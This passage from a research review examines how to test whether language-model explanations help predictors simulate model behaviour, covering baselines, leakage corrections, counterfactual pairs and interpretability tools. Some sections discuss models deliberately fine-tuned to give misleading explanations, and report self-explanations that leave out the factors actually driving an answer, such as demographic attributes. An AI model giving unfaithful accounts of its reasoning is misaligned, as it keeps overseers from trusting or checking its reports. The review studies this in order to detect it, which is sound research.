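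If the questions have correct answers, a predictor that can answer them will match an accurate target model without using the model's past outputs. ALMANACS avoids this by asking questions without correct answers. Hase and Bansal instead chose test items so that the target model got half of them wrong, so a predictor that always gives the correct answer matches the model on only 50% of items.

*ConSim* uses this balance to test *concept-based explanations*, which split a classifier's internal activations into components called concepts and describe each one by the words that activate it most. In its example prompt, the classifier sorts short biographies by occupation, and one concept is described by words such as "attorneys", "lawyers" and "counsel". The predictor, usually GPT-4o-mini, learns which concepts count for or against each class. When it could see the real class names, the explanations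 did not reliably change its accuracy. *ConSim* suggests that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and taking a shortcut.

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication that examines this shortcut. Antonin Poché also led the original study. The replication covers six text classification datasets and four openly available predictors with up to 15 billion parameters. It broadly reproduced the original ranking of concept methods, then added two other kinds of explanation. The main prompts were:

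| Prompt | Examples with the target model's outputs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | None | None |
| B2 | 20 | None |
| C1 | None | Important concepts for each class |
| C2 | 20 | Important concepts for each class |
| C3 | 20 | Important concepts for each class and each example |
| A | 20 | Weights for the words in each example |
| R | 20 | A written reason for each example's output |

Every prompt includes the task description and the class names, but none includes an explanation of the test item. B1 is the control for C1, and B2 for the other four.

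B1 is the description-only baseline that scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To see how many of the target model's errors it must have matched, let *a* be the share of the target model's correct answers that the predictor matches, and *e* the share of its errors that the predictor matches. With half of the test items in each group,

score = ½*a* + ½*e*, so *e* = 2 × score − *a*

Since *a* cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires *e* to be at least 0.4, meaning the predictor matched at least 40% of the target model's errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct answers, it must have matched 50% of the errors.

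The balance is only approximate among the test items, because it applies to all 40 items in a run, 20 of which are examples and 20 test items. One run's test items may include 8 errors or 12. Over the 50 runs for each dataset, these differences should largely cancel out, so always giving the correct answer should score within about two points of 50%.

A predictor may match so many of the target model's errors because two language models find the same biographies misleading, but some of these "errors" may be wrong labels in the dataset. Wrong labels are more common among items where the target model disagrees with the label than in the dataset as a whole. Suppose 4% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, and the target model gives the true answer 90% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. It then disagrees with the label on 13.2% of items, and the label is wrong on 27%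 of those. A predictor that always gives the true answer would score about 63% on the balanced test. Checking a sample of the supposed errors by hand would show how many come from wrong labels.

The IMDB film reviews are the clearest case of predictors solving the task instead of predicting the target model. With B1, every predictor matched the correct label more than 90% of the time. Across all prompts, the predictors matched the target model only 45–53% of the time, about as often as the correct answer did. On an unselected sample of reviews, the same behaviour would have looked like excellent prediction of any accurate target model.

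A balanced score gives errors far more weight than they normally have, so it does not estimate how predictable the target model is in ordinary use. If *a* is 0.95 and *e* is 0.45, the balanced score is 70%. For a target model that is right 90% of the time, the score on an unselected sample would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90%. Reporting *a* and *e* separately lets readers calculate either figure.

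### How much the explanations added

Concept explanations raised the average score for three of the four predictors, generally by one to three points over the matching control. Word weights gave a significant gain for only one predictor, Qwen-3.5-9B, and written reasons did not reliably help any.

The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, for which all five kinds of prompt with explanations scored below their controls, four of them significantly. Poché and colleagues note that it also matched the target models less well overall, and suggest that its weakness as a predictor may explain the result. Longer prompts may have distracted it. Excluding a predictor because its result goes the other way would bias the conclusion, so it is better to set a minimum score on the no-explanation control in advance and exclude any predictor that falls below it.

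The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions. Poché and colleagues used two groups of easily confused labels: anger, annoyance and neutral; and admiration, approval and caring. Scores without explanations were lower there, which left more room for improvement. Knowing how the target model separates anger from annoyance is also more useful than general knowledge when a text could express either.

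Poché and colleagues propose that the predictors' answers depend mainly on what they already know about the task, with explanations changing them only slightly. They offer several further observations in support:

- Any two prompts led to the same prediction 77–90% of the time on average, even when one of them was B1.
- Two concept methods gave very different descriptions of the class "dentist" but had the same average score, 0.712, on the group of medical occupations. One listed terms such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for the class. The other listed academic terms such as "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it.
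- The standard prompt asks the predictor to classify the text and does not mention another model. When Poché and colleagues told Qwen-3.5-9B to reproduce a classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", its scores generally fell.

They caution that none of this proves the explanations go unused. Two prompts that agree on 85% of items still differ on 15%, and the explanation may have caused some of those differences. The dentist example also doesn't prove that the predictor ignored the concepts, because academic terms may have counted against "dentist" in the target model. As with any small uplift, the explanations or the predictors may be at fault. Since the pattern recurs across different kinds of explanation, a common weakness in the test is more likely than a separate failure of each method, but the results don't establish this. The findings may not extend to larger predictors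 or to those that reason before answering, which Poché and colleagues did not test.

### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* tries to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". A predictor may still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to learn from the examples or the explanations which label stands for surgeons. Explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions when the names were hidden, which seemed to show that they were useful without the shortcut.

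But an explanation can also help by revealing which label stands for which class. If it links "Class_6" to a concept with the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "counsel", the predictor can infer that Class_6 means attorneys and go back to solving the task. With three classes and a balanced test, guessing scores 33%, while using the class names and always giving the correct answer scores 50%. An explanation could therefore raise the score by up to 17 points just by revealing what the labels mean.

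This translation is more useful because of the balancing, which makes it harder to work out from the learning examples what each label means. The examples come from the same 40 items as the test, so the target model got about half of them wrong. About half of the surgeons' biographies in the examples therefore have another occupation's label.

To measure the effect, Poché and colleagues introduced a baseline called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each concept is the name of a class. Explaining the prediction "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon" is useless when the class names are visible, but when they are hidden, the same explanation reveals which class the label stands for.

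With visible names, this baseline scored only 0.2 points above the no-explanation control, which was not a significant difference. With hidden names, it scored 13.8 points above the control, more than any concept method tested. The closest method, a sparse autoencoder (a small neural network that represents activations as combinations of a few active features), scored 11.6 points above the control.

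A list of class names did better than the sparse autoencoder, although the list contains no information about how this model differs from any other. Without that comparison, a researcher would have reported the sparse autoencoder's 11.6-point gain over the control as evidence that it explains the target model well. Some of the gain may still reflect real information about the target model, but the test cannot separate that from the translation. Hiding the class names inside the explanations too would not solve the problem, since "teeth" identifies dentists almost as clearly as "dentist" does. Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline like the list of class names whenever class names are hidden.

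### Explanations that state the answer

Leakage is more direct when the predictor sees an explanation of the answer it has to predict. If a target model explains its choice with "The answer is exhaustion", the predictor will get the answer right without learning why the model chose it. *REV* (2022), which proposes another way to score written explanations, points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such an explanation from one that gives a reason.

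Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, known as LAS. They trained one predictor to work from the question *x*, the explanation *e*, or both. Let *c*(*x*, *e*) be 1 if it predicts the target model's answer correctly from both and 0 if it doesn't, and define *c*(*x*) and *c*(*e*) in the same way for the question alone and the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if *c*(*e*) = 1, meaning that the predictor can get the answer without the question. Then

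LAS₀ = average of *c*(*x*, *e*) − *c*(*x*) over the non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average of *c*(*x*, *e*) − *c*(*x*) over the leaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Each average is the uplift over the question alone. The two groups get equal weight because most explanations leak, and the leaking group would otherwise dominate. By this definition, about 85% of human explanations leaked on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% leaked on a set about whether one sentence follows from another.

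Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the predictor's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 40%. The ordinary uplift is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20, or 34 points. LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (40 − 20)/2, or 10 points.

The correction can change which explanations look best. On the common-sense questions, one target model wrote explanations to justify answers it had already chosen. The predictor was 92.3% accurate with these explanations and 90.1% accurate with human explanations of human answers. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points (margin of error 4.0), compared with 14.7 for the human ones. Hase and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

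LAS reduces the reward for leaking but does not remove it. An explanation that only states the answer still adds a full point to the leaking group if the predictor could not have guessed the answer from the question. When nearly all explanations leak, LAS₀ is unstable because it depends on very few items. *RORA* (2024), a later method for scoring written explanations, warns that widespread leakage may outweigh the effect of averaging the two groups.

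The division into groups is also imprecise. All the questions had three options, so a predictor guessing at random would classify about a third of uninformative explanations as leaking. Good explanations may leak too, because a convincing reason often points to one answer. Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault in itself. The scores also depended on the predictor. For human explanations on the sentence task, using a different predictor lowered LAS from 4.3 points to −1.1, though the margins of error were two to three points.

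### Withholding the explanation of the test item

A simpler remedy is never to show the predictor an explanation of the answer it has to predict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives the predictor explanations only during training. To show why this is needed, the paper describes a "Trojan" explanation that highlights the first word of a text if the answer is 0 and the second word if it is 1. A predictor that sees this explanation for a test item can read off the answer, but seeing it for past items doesn't help it predict the answer for a new one.

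Useful explanations can still show an effect under this rule. In one experiment, Pruthi and colleagues trained a predictor on 600 film reviews to predict people's judgments instead of a target model's outputs. Training it to attend to the passages that people had highlighted as reasons raised its accuracy on new reviews from 75.5% to 81.5%. Training it to predict the highlighted passages as a second task did not help (75.2%), so the measured value of an explanation depends on how the predictor uses it.

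ALMANACS and *ConSim* also withhold explanations of test items. This prevents an explanation from stating the answer to a particular question, the leak that LAS is meant to control for, but explanations can still translate hidden labels, because a translation learned from past items works just as well on new ones. Classes-as-concepts won under this rule.

Withholding also rules out explanations that are informative only about their own case. "I refused because the order was two years old" may help a lot in predicting the response to that request and similar ones, but little in predicting the response to a request involving a damaged item. Counterfactual tests are a compromise, because the altered question stays close to the one that was explained.

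### Which controls to run, and in what order

The easiest controls should come first, because a bad result may make the later ones unnecessary. For questions with correct answers, the first control should be a test set of which the target model got half wrong.

1. **Always give the correct answer.** This requires no language model. On a balanced set it scores 50%, and on an unselected set it scores the target model's accuracy. If the predictor with explanations does no better, it may simply be solving the task.
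2. **Give the predictor only the task description and class names.** A score well above the first one means that the predictor already shares some of the target model's errors, or that some of the dataset's labels are wrong. Explanations deserve no credit for this part of the score.
3. **Add the examples with the target model's outputs.** This is the no-explanation control. If it scores no higher than the description alone, the predictor has learned nothing measurable from the examples. Try harder questions or a more capable predictor before concluding anything about explanations.
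4. **If the class names are hidden, add a list that reveals them.** An explanation that beats the no-explanation control but not this list may only be translating the labels. One that beats both must be helping in some other way.
5. **If the predictor sees explanations of the test items, give it the explanation without the question.** A score above guessing means that the explanations leak. The researcher can then withhold them or report the leaking and non-leaking groups separately.
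6. **Swap in explanations of a different target model.** Use a model that does the same task but makes different errors. If the uplift remains, it comes from general hints about the task or from the extra text, not from information about this target model.

Suppose the class names are visible, the test set is balanced, and the explanations cover only past items. Always giving the correct answer scores 50%, the description alone 66%, the description with examples 67%, and the same prompt with explanations 70%. The explanations add three points, and they cannot have leaked the test answers or translated any labels. If explanations of a different target model also score 70%, the uplift is no evidence that the original explanations describe this one. If the other model's explanations score 67%, the uplift probably comes from information about this target model. To confirm this, the researcher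 should repeat the comparison with a second predictor and enough test items to measure a three-point difference reliably.

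## Testing whether explanations add to the baseline

A researcher can give an explanation to a predictor either by putting it in a language model's prompt or by using it to train a smaller model. Each method needs its own no-explanation control, and the same explanation can look useful in only one of the two tests.

### Prompting a predictor or training a student

The prompting design is the one used in ALMANACS: the same language model makes its forecasts with and without explanations in its prompt.

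In the training design, the researcher trains two copies of a small language model, called *students* or *agent models*, to reproduce the target model's answers. One learns from questions and answers only, while the other also learns from explanations. Both then answer new questions that come without explanations.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applies both designs to the same material. Its three target models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answer questions about short encyclopedia passages, or reply "NA" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Each of the 1,204 test items pairs two questions about one passage. In the prompting design, GPT-5-mini receives the first question and the target model's answer, with or without an explanation, and predicts the target model's answer to the second question.

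In the training design, the student has 3 billion parameters and minimises

*L* = *L*(answer) + *λ* × *L*(explanation)

Each term is the student's cross-entropy loss on that part of the target model's text. Both students write some reasoning along with their answer, but the control student has *λ* = 0, so it doesn't learn to imitate the explanations.

The control student is trained on the same questions and answers, so the comparison controls for what a model of that size can learn from them. It does not control for the dozens of extra words in each explanation, which may make the student trained on them better at reading passages in general. A third student, trained on a different model's explanations, would show how much of the gain is specific to this target model.

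The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points, for two of the target models.

| Explanation | Prompting, Llama | Prompting, Mistral | Training, Llama | Training, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 3.3 |

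With 1,204 items, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The drop for the most important sentence is far larger, possibly because the published prompts for GPT-5-mini leave out the passage, which the target models and the students read. One test question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed 1890. When given the target model's reasoning, which included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted "NA". The reasoning supplied information that GPT-5-mini could have found in the passage.

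Choosing the right sentence still mattered, since a random sentence raised Llama's exact matches by only 4.5 points. But the chosen sentence may be the most useful part of the passage for both questions. To check this, a researcher would have to repeat the test with the passage in both prompts.

The same issue affects all explanations that highlight parts of the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes highlights of single tokens, interacting pairs of tokens and interacting spans of text. A predictor that reads the whole input already has the highlighted words, so it can learn from the highlights only which words mattered. For a student, the matched control is another student trained on the same inputs and answers without the highlights. It is also useful to train a control student with random highlights, because marking any words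 may change what a student attends to.

### Pairs of nearly identical records

Chen and colleagues brought counterfactual tests to large language models in 2023. For each explained answer, a language model wrote follow-up questions, and a predictor had to infer the target model's answers to them from the explanation. Mayne and colleagues point out that the study had no control measuring the predictor's accuracy without explanations.

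A follow-up question can also fail to test an explanation if its answer depends on information the explanation doesn't include. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the target model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, one also needs the weight it would give for a dollar bill, which is not in the explanation.

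Mayne and colleagues avoided this by taking both cases from real data. Six of their seven datasets are tables with 8 to 13 features per record, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The procedure was:

1. Group numerical features into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and turn each record into a short description.
2. Pair it with another record that differs in at most two features, keeping a mix of true outcomes among the candidates.
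3. Ask the target model for a Yes/No judgment on both records and an explanation of the first.
4. Ask five language models to predict the second judgment, without and then with the explanation.

The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. The two dilemmas in each pair involve the same kinds of people in different numbers. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

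Explanations improved average prediction accuracy for all 18 target models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the baseline's errors. Larger models did not always give more useful explanations. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the highest NSG, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

In the side test with a weaker baseline, described earlier, the gains stayed positive and statistically significant for all six Qwen 3 models. This is only weak evidence that the result is robust, because a stronger baseline would be a harder test.

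### When every predictor is wrong

An explanation counts as "highly misleading" in this study if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. Among the ten target models with published figures, the share of highly misleading explanations ranges from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B.

In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It reversed its prediction for a divorced black woman in the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

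These are good examples of explanations that leave out something important, but the rates are harder to interpret. The definition includes cases where all five predictors may have been wrong even before they read the explanation. Other cases may come from randomness in the target model, which answered each question only once. The oracle figures imply that even a perfect predictor would be wrong about 6.4% of the time for Qwen3-32B, whose misleading rate is 7.4%, and about 2.6% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, whose misleading rate is 6.2%. The missing control is the share of pairs on which all five predictors are wrong without the explanation.

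### Repeating the first answer

The two records in a pair are so similar that the target model will often give the same answer to both. A very simple baseline would use the model's answer to the first record as the prediction for the second.

The language models used as predictors did not follow this rule closely enough. When the target model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues describe this as correcting a bias in the predictors. Explanations may therefore help largely by making the predictor more likely to stick with the original answer, which they could do without describing how the target model decides.

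The published figures allow a rough check. For Qwen3-32B in the role of predictor, explanations cut false changes by 18.4 points and raised accuracy by 11.9 points. Let *s* be the share of pairs on which the target models kept their answer, and *g* the gain on the remaining pairs. Then

11.9 = 18.4*s* + *g*(1 − *s*)

If *s* is 65%, the reduction in false changes accounts for the entire gain. If *s* is higher, *g* is negative, so explanations made this predictor worse at spotting genuine changes. The published figures are not enough to calculate *s*, but they limit it to about 90% at most.

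Repeating the first answer would score exactly *s*. If *s* were 85%, this rule would beat all five predictors, the best of which reached 84.2% with explanations. If *s* were 60%, the rule would do much worse than any of them, and the explanations would look more impressive. Hase and Bansal avoided this uncertainty by choosing edits so that half left the output unchanged. Mayne and colleagues instead balanced the true outcomes of the records, which does not fix how often the target model changes its answer.

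### Adding a trained classifier

The no-explanation control in this study uses only one past answer, although the researchers had recorded many more. A simple classifier could learn from those with almost no extra work. The following discussion of what it would add is based on reasoning, not measurement.

Suppose a target model predicts that an employee will leave, and a second employee differs only in having been at the company longer and having a higher degree. The first prediction alone does not show which difference matters more. If the model's explanation cites the first employee's short time at the company, a reader would expect it to predict that the second employee will stay. Logistic regression can learn the same thing from the target model's answers about other employees. For example, if the regression gives the first employee log-odds of 1 for the answer "leave", and the longer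 tenure lowers this by 2 while the degree raises it by 0.3, the second employee's log-odds are −0.7, and the probability of that answer falls from 73% to 33%.

This method suits tables well because every record has the same few features, so the classifier needs no embeddings and has only a few dozen weights to fit. It should not train on any record whose answer it will predict, even if that record also appears in other pairs. If a weighted sum misses important combinations of features, a small decision tree may do better.

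When Qwen3-32B was the target model, explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. If a classifier trained on the model's past answers scored 76%, the explanations would clearly be more useful. If it scored 88%, the past answers would be the better source for anyone who had them, although the explanations might still add something. To test this, the researcher could include the classifier's forecast in the prompts with and without explanations and measure the uplift again.

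The classifier would almost certainly predict at least one target model, Qwen3-0.6B, more accurately than the language models did, because Qwen3-0.6B almost always picked the same answer. If it picked that answer for even 80% of the records, always guessing it would score 80%, while the language models reached only 69.5% with explanations.

The study's control is still appropriate for a patient who receives one diagnosis and one explanation, because that patient has no record of other cases. An auditor with thousands of past answers should instead test whether explanations improve on the classifier.

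### Borrowing another model's explanation

To see how much of the gain was specific to the target model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They compared the three best models in each family.

| Family of the target model | NSG, own explanation | NSG, borrowed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
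| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than borrowed ones in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. But borrowed explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore comes from something other than information specific to the target model, such as reasons that many models share or encouragement to keep the original answer.

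*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar result with passage questions, even though its questions, target models and measures differed from the other study's. A target model's own step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 21.5 points on average, and another model's reasoning raised them by 19.6 points, or 91% as much.

The specific part of an explanation can still determine whether a prediction is right in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she was new, while Claude's emphasized her low pay in an entry-level job. When her description was changed to give her longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's response to the change when they had that model's explanation, and were wrong when they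 had the other model's.

The experiment by Mayne and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The models that supplied the borrowed explanations were explaining their own answers and had not been shown any of the target model's behaviour. A fairer baseline would use a model that is shown several hundred of the target model's answers before it writes an explanation.

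### Weak and strong predictors

An explanation that helps one predictor may be useless or harmful to another. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested this with Yes/No questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The target models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-up questions, and the other four came from specific edits, such as replacing a key term or changing "all" to "some".

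Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. Reasoning written before the answer and reasons written afterwards helped about equally. The gain also depended on the edit. When the follow-up question included extra facts, the stronger predictor was already right 62.7% of the time without explanations, which left less room for improvement.

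These gains are much larger than those of Mayne and colleagues, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker predictor's accuracy on the same questions was 40.5%, worse than tossing a coin. The study reports how often predictors made a guess at all, so overall accuracy probably counts a refusal to guess as an error. A predictor that guesses on only 40% of the questions and is right on 80% of those has an overall accuracy of 32%. If an explanation merely prompts it to guess at random between two answers on the rest, its accuracy rises by 30 points. Requiring a guess on every question in both conditions would rule this out.

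The study also tested people, using GPT-4's explanations for 50 questions with seven follow-ups each. Participants predicted the answers of a "robot", rated their confidence and gave a reason for each guess. Explanations improved their predictions too. This supports using language models as predictors, at least to find the direction of the effect, though it does not show that people and language models gain equally.

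The five predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study follow the same pattern. Qwen3-32B, the weakest predictor without explanations, gained 11.9 points from them, and Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, gained 4.8. A strong predictor may already have inferred much of the explanation's content.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations with language models and had an AI agent investigate its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Each investigation produced a written explanation and a set of tested edits, only some of which changed the behaviour.

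Karvonen and colleagues trained two target models on these written explanations, then tested whether new explanations written by the trained models helped other language models predict the effects of edits in new investigations. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong.

The same explanations can raise one predictor's accuracy and lower another's. Suppose the explanations point to the right prediction 70% of the time and predictors always follow them, so that every predictor's accuracy becomes 70%. A predictor that would have scored 60% alone gains ten points, while one that would have scored 80% loses ten. A study that uses only a weak predictor could therefore report a large improvement from explanations that would lower the accuracy of a better one.

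The effects of the edits in these investigations are also hard to predict, because the agent thought even the ineffective edits were promising enough to test. A plausible explanation may support a false claim as easily as a true one. But in tables of patients or employees, a plausible reason is more likely to be close to the target model's real reason.

### Why the 2023 result was different

ALMANACS found no reliable improvement in prediction from any explanation, including the target models' own rationalizations. Its test differs from Mayne and colleagues' test in several ways.

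| | ALMANACS | Mayne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Past answers shown to the predictor | Ten | One |
| Cases explained | The ten past questions | One nearly identical case |
| Changes in the test case | New phrases in a familiar scenario | Up to two features in most datasets |
| Questions | Invented scenarios with no correct answer | Mostly predictions about real records |
| Target models | Two small models from 2023 | 18 newer models |

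In both tests, the explained case differs from the case to be predicted, but the two are much closer in Mayne and colleagues' newer study than in ALMANACS. In ALMANACS, even the nearest past question usually differs in at least two of five phrases. This distance matters, since NSG for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues allowed the records to differ in up to one, three and then five features.

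The type of question probably matters even more. Average NSG was 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas, the dataset most like ALMANACS. All four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had significantly negative scores there, including −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. In a separate test on questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. On moral and social questions, then, the 2026 results are much closer to the 2023 results than the headline figures are. One possible reason is that models can explain how they weigh medical symptoms, but their choices between two groups of strangers depend on chance or on details they don't mention.

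The small size of the target models does not by itself explain the null result, because Gemma 3 4B is about the same size as the smaller ALMANACS model and its explanations had the highest NSG of all. How a model was trained may matter more. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages in the training of Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models. NSG stayed flat or fell while the models learned to predict text, and rose during the later stages that turned them into assistants. The two ALMANACS models came from an earlier period, when assistant training was usually simpler.

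The difference nobody has tested directly is the number of past answers the predictor sees. With one answer, a predictor has almost no evidence about which features matter, so an explanation can add a lot. With ten similar examples, it may already be able to infer the pattern, as in the classifier argument. A researcher could settle this by reusing the pairs of Mayne and colleagues and adding zero, ten or a hundred of the target model's other answers to both prompts. If the uplift disappeared at ten, the number of examples would be enough to explain a null result like that of ALMANACS, even if the explanations were good. If the uplift remained at a hundred, the explanations would contain information that is hard to infer from past answers.

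## Testing tools that read the model's internals

White-box tools read activations, gradients or weights, which never appear in a record of questions and answers, but what they report can still repeat information in that record. For example, a tool might report that concepts related to cars are active while a model answers a question about cars. The report is accurate but useless for prediction, because anyone who has read the question already knows that it is about cars. Tests of white-box tools therefore need the same kind of control as tests of explanations, namely a predictor given the same inputs and past answers.

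### What a small amount of information allows

Zhong and colleagues proved for *Pando* that a tool can raise an ideal predictor's accuracy by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the conditional mutual information, or the information about the answer that only the tool's output provides. If *I* is 0.01 nats, the gain is at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. A gain of 5 points requires *I* to be at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats.

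The proof starts from the fact that an ideal predictor always picks the more likely answer, so the tool's output cannot raise its accuracy by more than the average amount it shifts the probability of Yes. Pinsker's inequality then limits that shift, because the total variation distance between two forecasts is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. The average KL divergence is the mutual information.

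The actual gain in accuracy can be far below the limit. Suppose the record supports a 70% chance of Yes, and the tool's output moves this to 60% or 80%, equally often. The output carries 0.024 nats of information, which would allow a gain of up to 11 percentage points, but accuracy does not change because the best prediction is Yes in both cases. An ideal predictor's average logarithmic penalty would still fall by 0.024 nats, the mutual information. Testing a tool on accuracy alone can therefore miss useful information in its output.

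### Tools and planted rules

Sometimes a researcher could learn what a tool reveals just by asking the model. To control for this, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 720 times. Each version learned its own random decision tree from 100,000 examples, and they kept only versions that were more than 95% accurate. The trees decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether an AI system violates a policy. The versions fall into three equal groups:

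- **No explanation:** the model learned to give only the answer.
- **Faithful explanation:** it also learned to cite the fields that determine the answer.
- **Misleading explanation:** it learned to cite a rule that shares no fields with the real one.

For each version, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output for those inputs. It wrote a hypothesis about the rule the model was following, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. Only the tool's output differed between conditions, so the condition without a tool is a matched control.

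The table shows accuracy in per cent. The 90% margins of error are about two points for most rows.

| Predictor | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Language model alone | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| With the model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
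| With gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| With relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Tree voting, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Researchers got the stated reason by starting the reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue. Circuit tracing maps which internal features influence one another on the way to the output. The gradient method scores each field by how sensitive the answer is to the words in it. Relevance patching uses a modified version of the same calculation.

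When the model explained itself faithfully, its stated reason was more useful than any tool. When it didn't, relevance patching helped most and plain gradients came second. None of the other tools beat the control by more than half a point in any group.

The gain from relevance patching also depended on how complicated the rule was. Without explanations, it was 2.2 points for rules of depth one, about 6.5 for depths two and three, and 3.6 for depth four. A predictor can usually work out a depth-one rule, which has a single check, from ten answers alone. A full tree of depth four has 15 checks, and ten answers are too few to determine them all, even if the predictor knows which fields matter. On depth-four rules, copying the nearest neighbour (59.0%) did slightly better than the language model alone (57.2%).

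### Comparing the tools with tree voting

Tree voting uses none of the model's internals. It takes a vote among random decision trees that fit the ten answers. On the models with misleading explanations, it did almost as well as relevance patching. Averaged over the three groups, relevance patching scored 79.3%, tree voting 77.3%, gradients 77.1% and the language model alone 74.3%. Relevance patching therefore beat its matched control, the language model alone, by five points but beat tree voting by only two, and plain gradients did no better than tree voting.

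Much of what the best tool contributed may thus have been available from the ten answers, even though GPT-5.1 failed to extract it. But Zhong and colleagues gave tree voting the form of the rule and candidate thresholds taken from the test inputs, and GPT-5.1 received neither. GPT-5.1 is therefore the fairer baseline for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of rule a model follows.

The near-tie in the misleading group needs some caution too. Tree voting ignores explanations, yet its accuracy varied from 76.3% to 78.5% between groups, probably because each group contains different random rules. Those differences in rules could easily produce a gap of one or two points in a single group.

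A direct test would give tree voting the relevance scores, so that trees using high-scoring fields got more weight. In the closest experiment, an automated search, the programming agent Claude Code tried 78 ways of improving the predictor over about 25 hours. Its best version combined relevance scores with candidate rules built by a program. It beat tree voting by 6.5 points on the car models without explanations, the kind it was developed on. The lead fell to 3 points on the other two scenarios and 1 point on the models with misleading explanations. The relevance scores do seem to add some information to a rule search, but only a little outside the development setting.

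Relevance patching's advantage also depends on the number of recorded answers. With only three, it led the language model alone by about ten points in the groups without faithful explanations, and the gap narrowed as the record grew. It would be useful to report how many extra answers give the same improvement as the tool, since most auditors would ask the model ten more questions instead if that worked as well.

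### What the successful tools measure

Zhong and colleagues also examined why gradients helped when most other readouts did not. For the car models, they split the variation in each tool's scores by the field's identity, its value, and whether it was part of the planted rule. The field's value explained 2% or less for every tool. For relevance patching, rule membership explained 56% of the variation and field identity 3%. For the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into candidate words, rule membership explained 2% and field identity 47%. Its scores mostly reflected that some field names get higher scores than others, whatever the rule.

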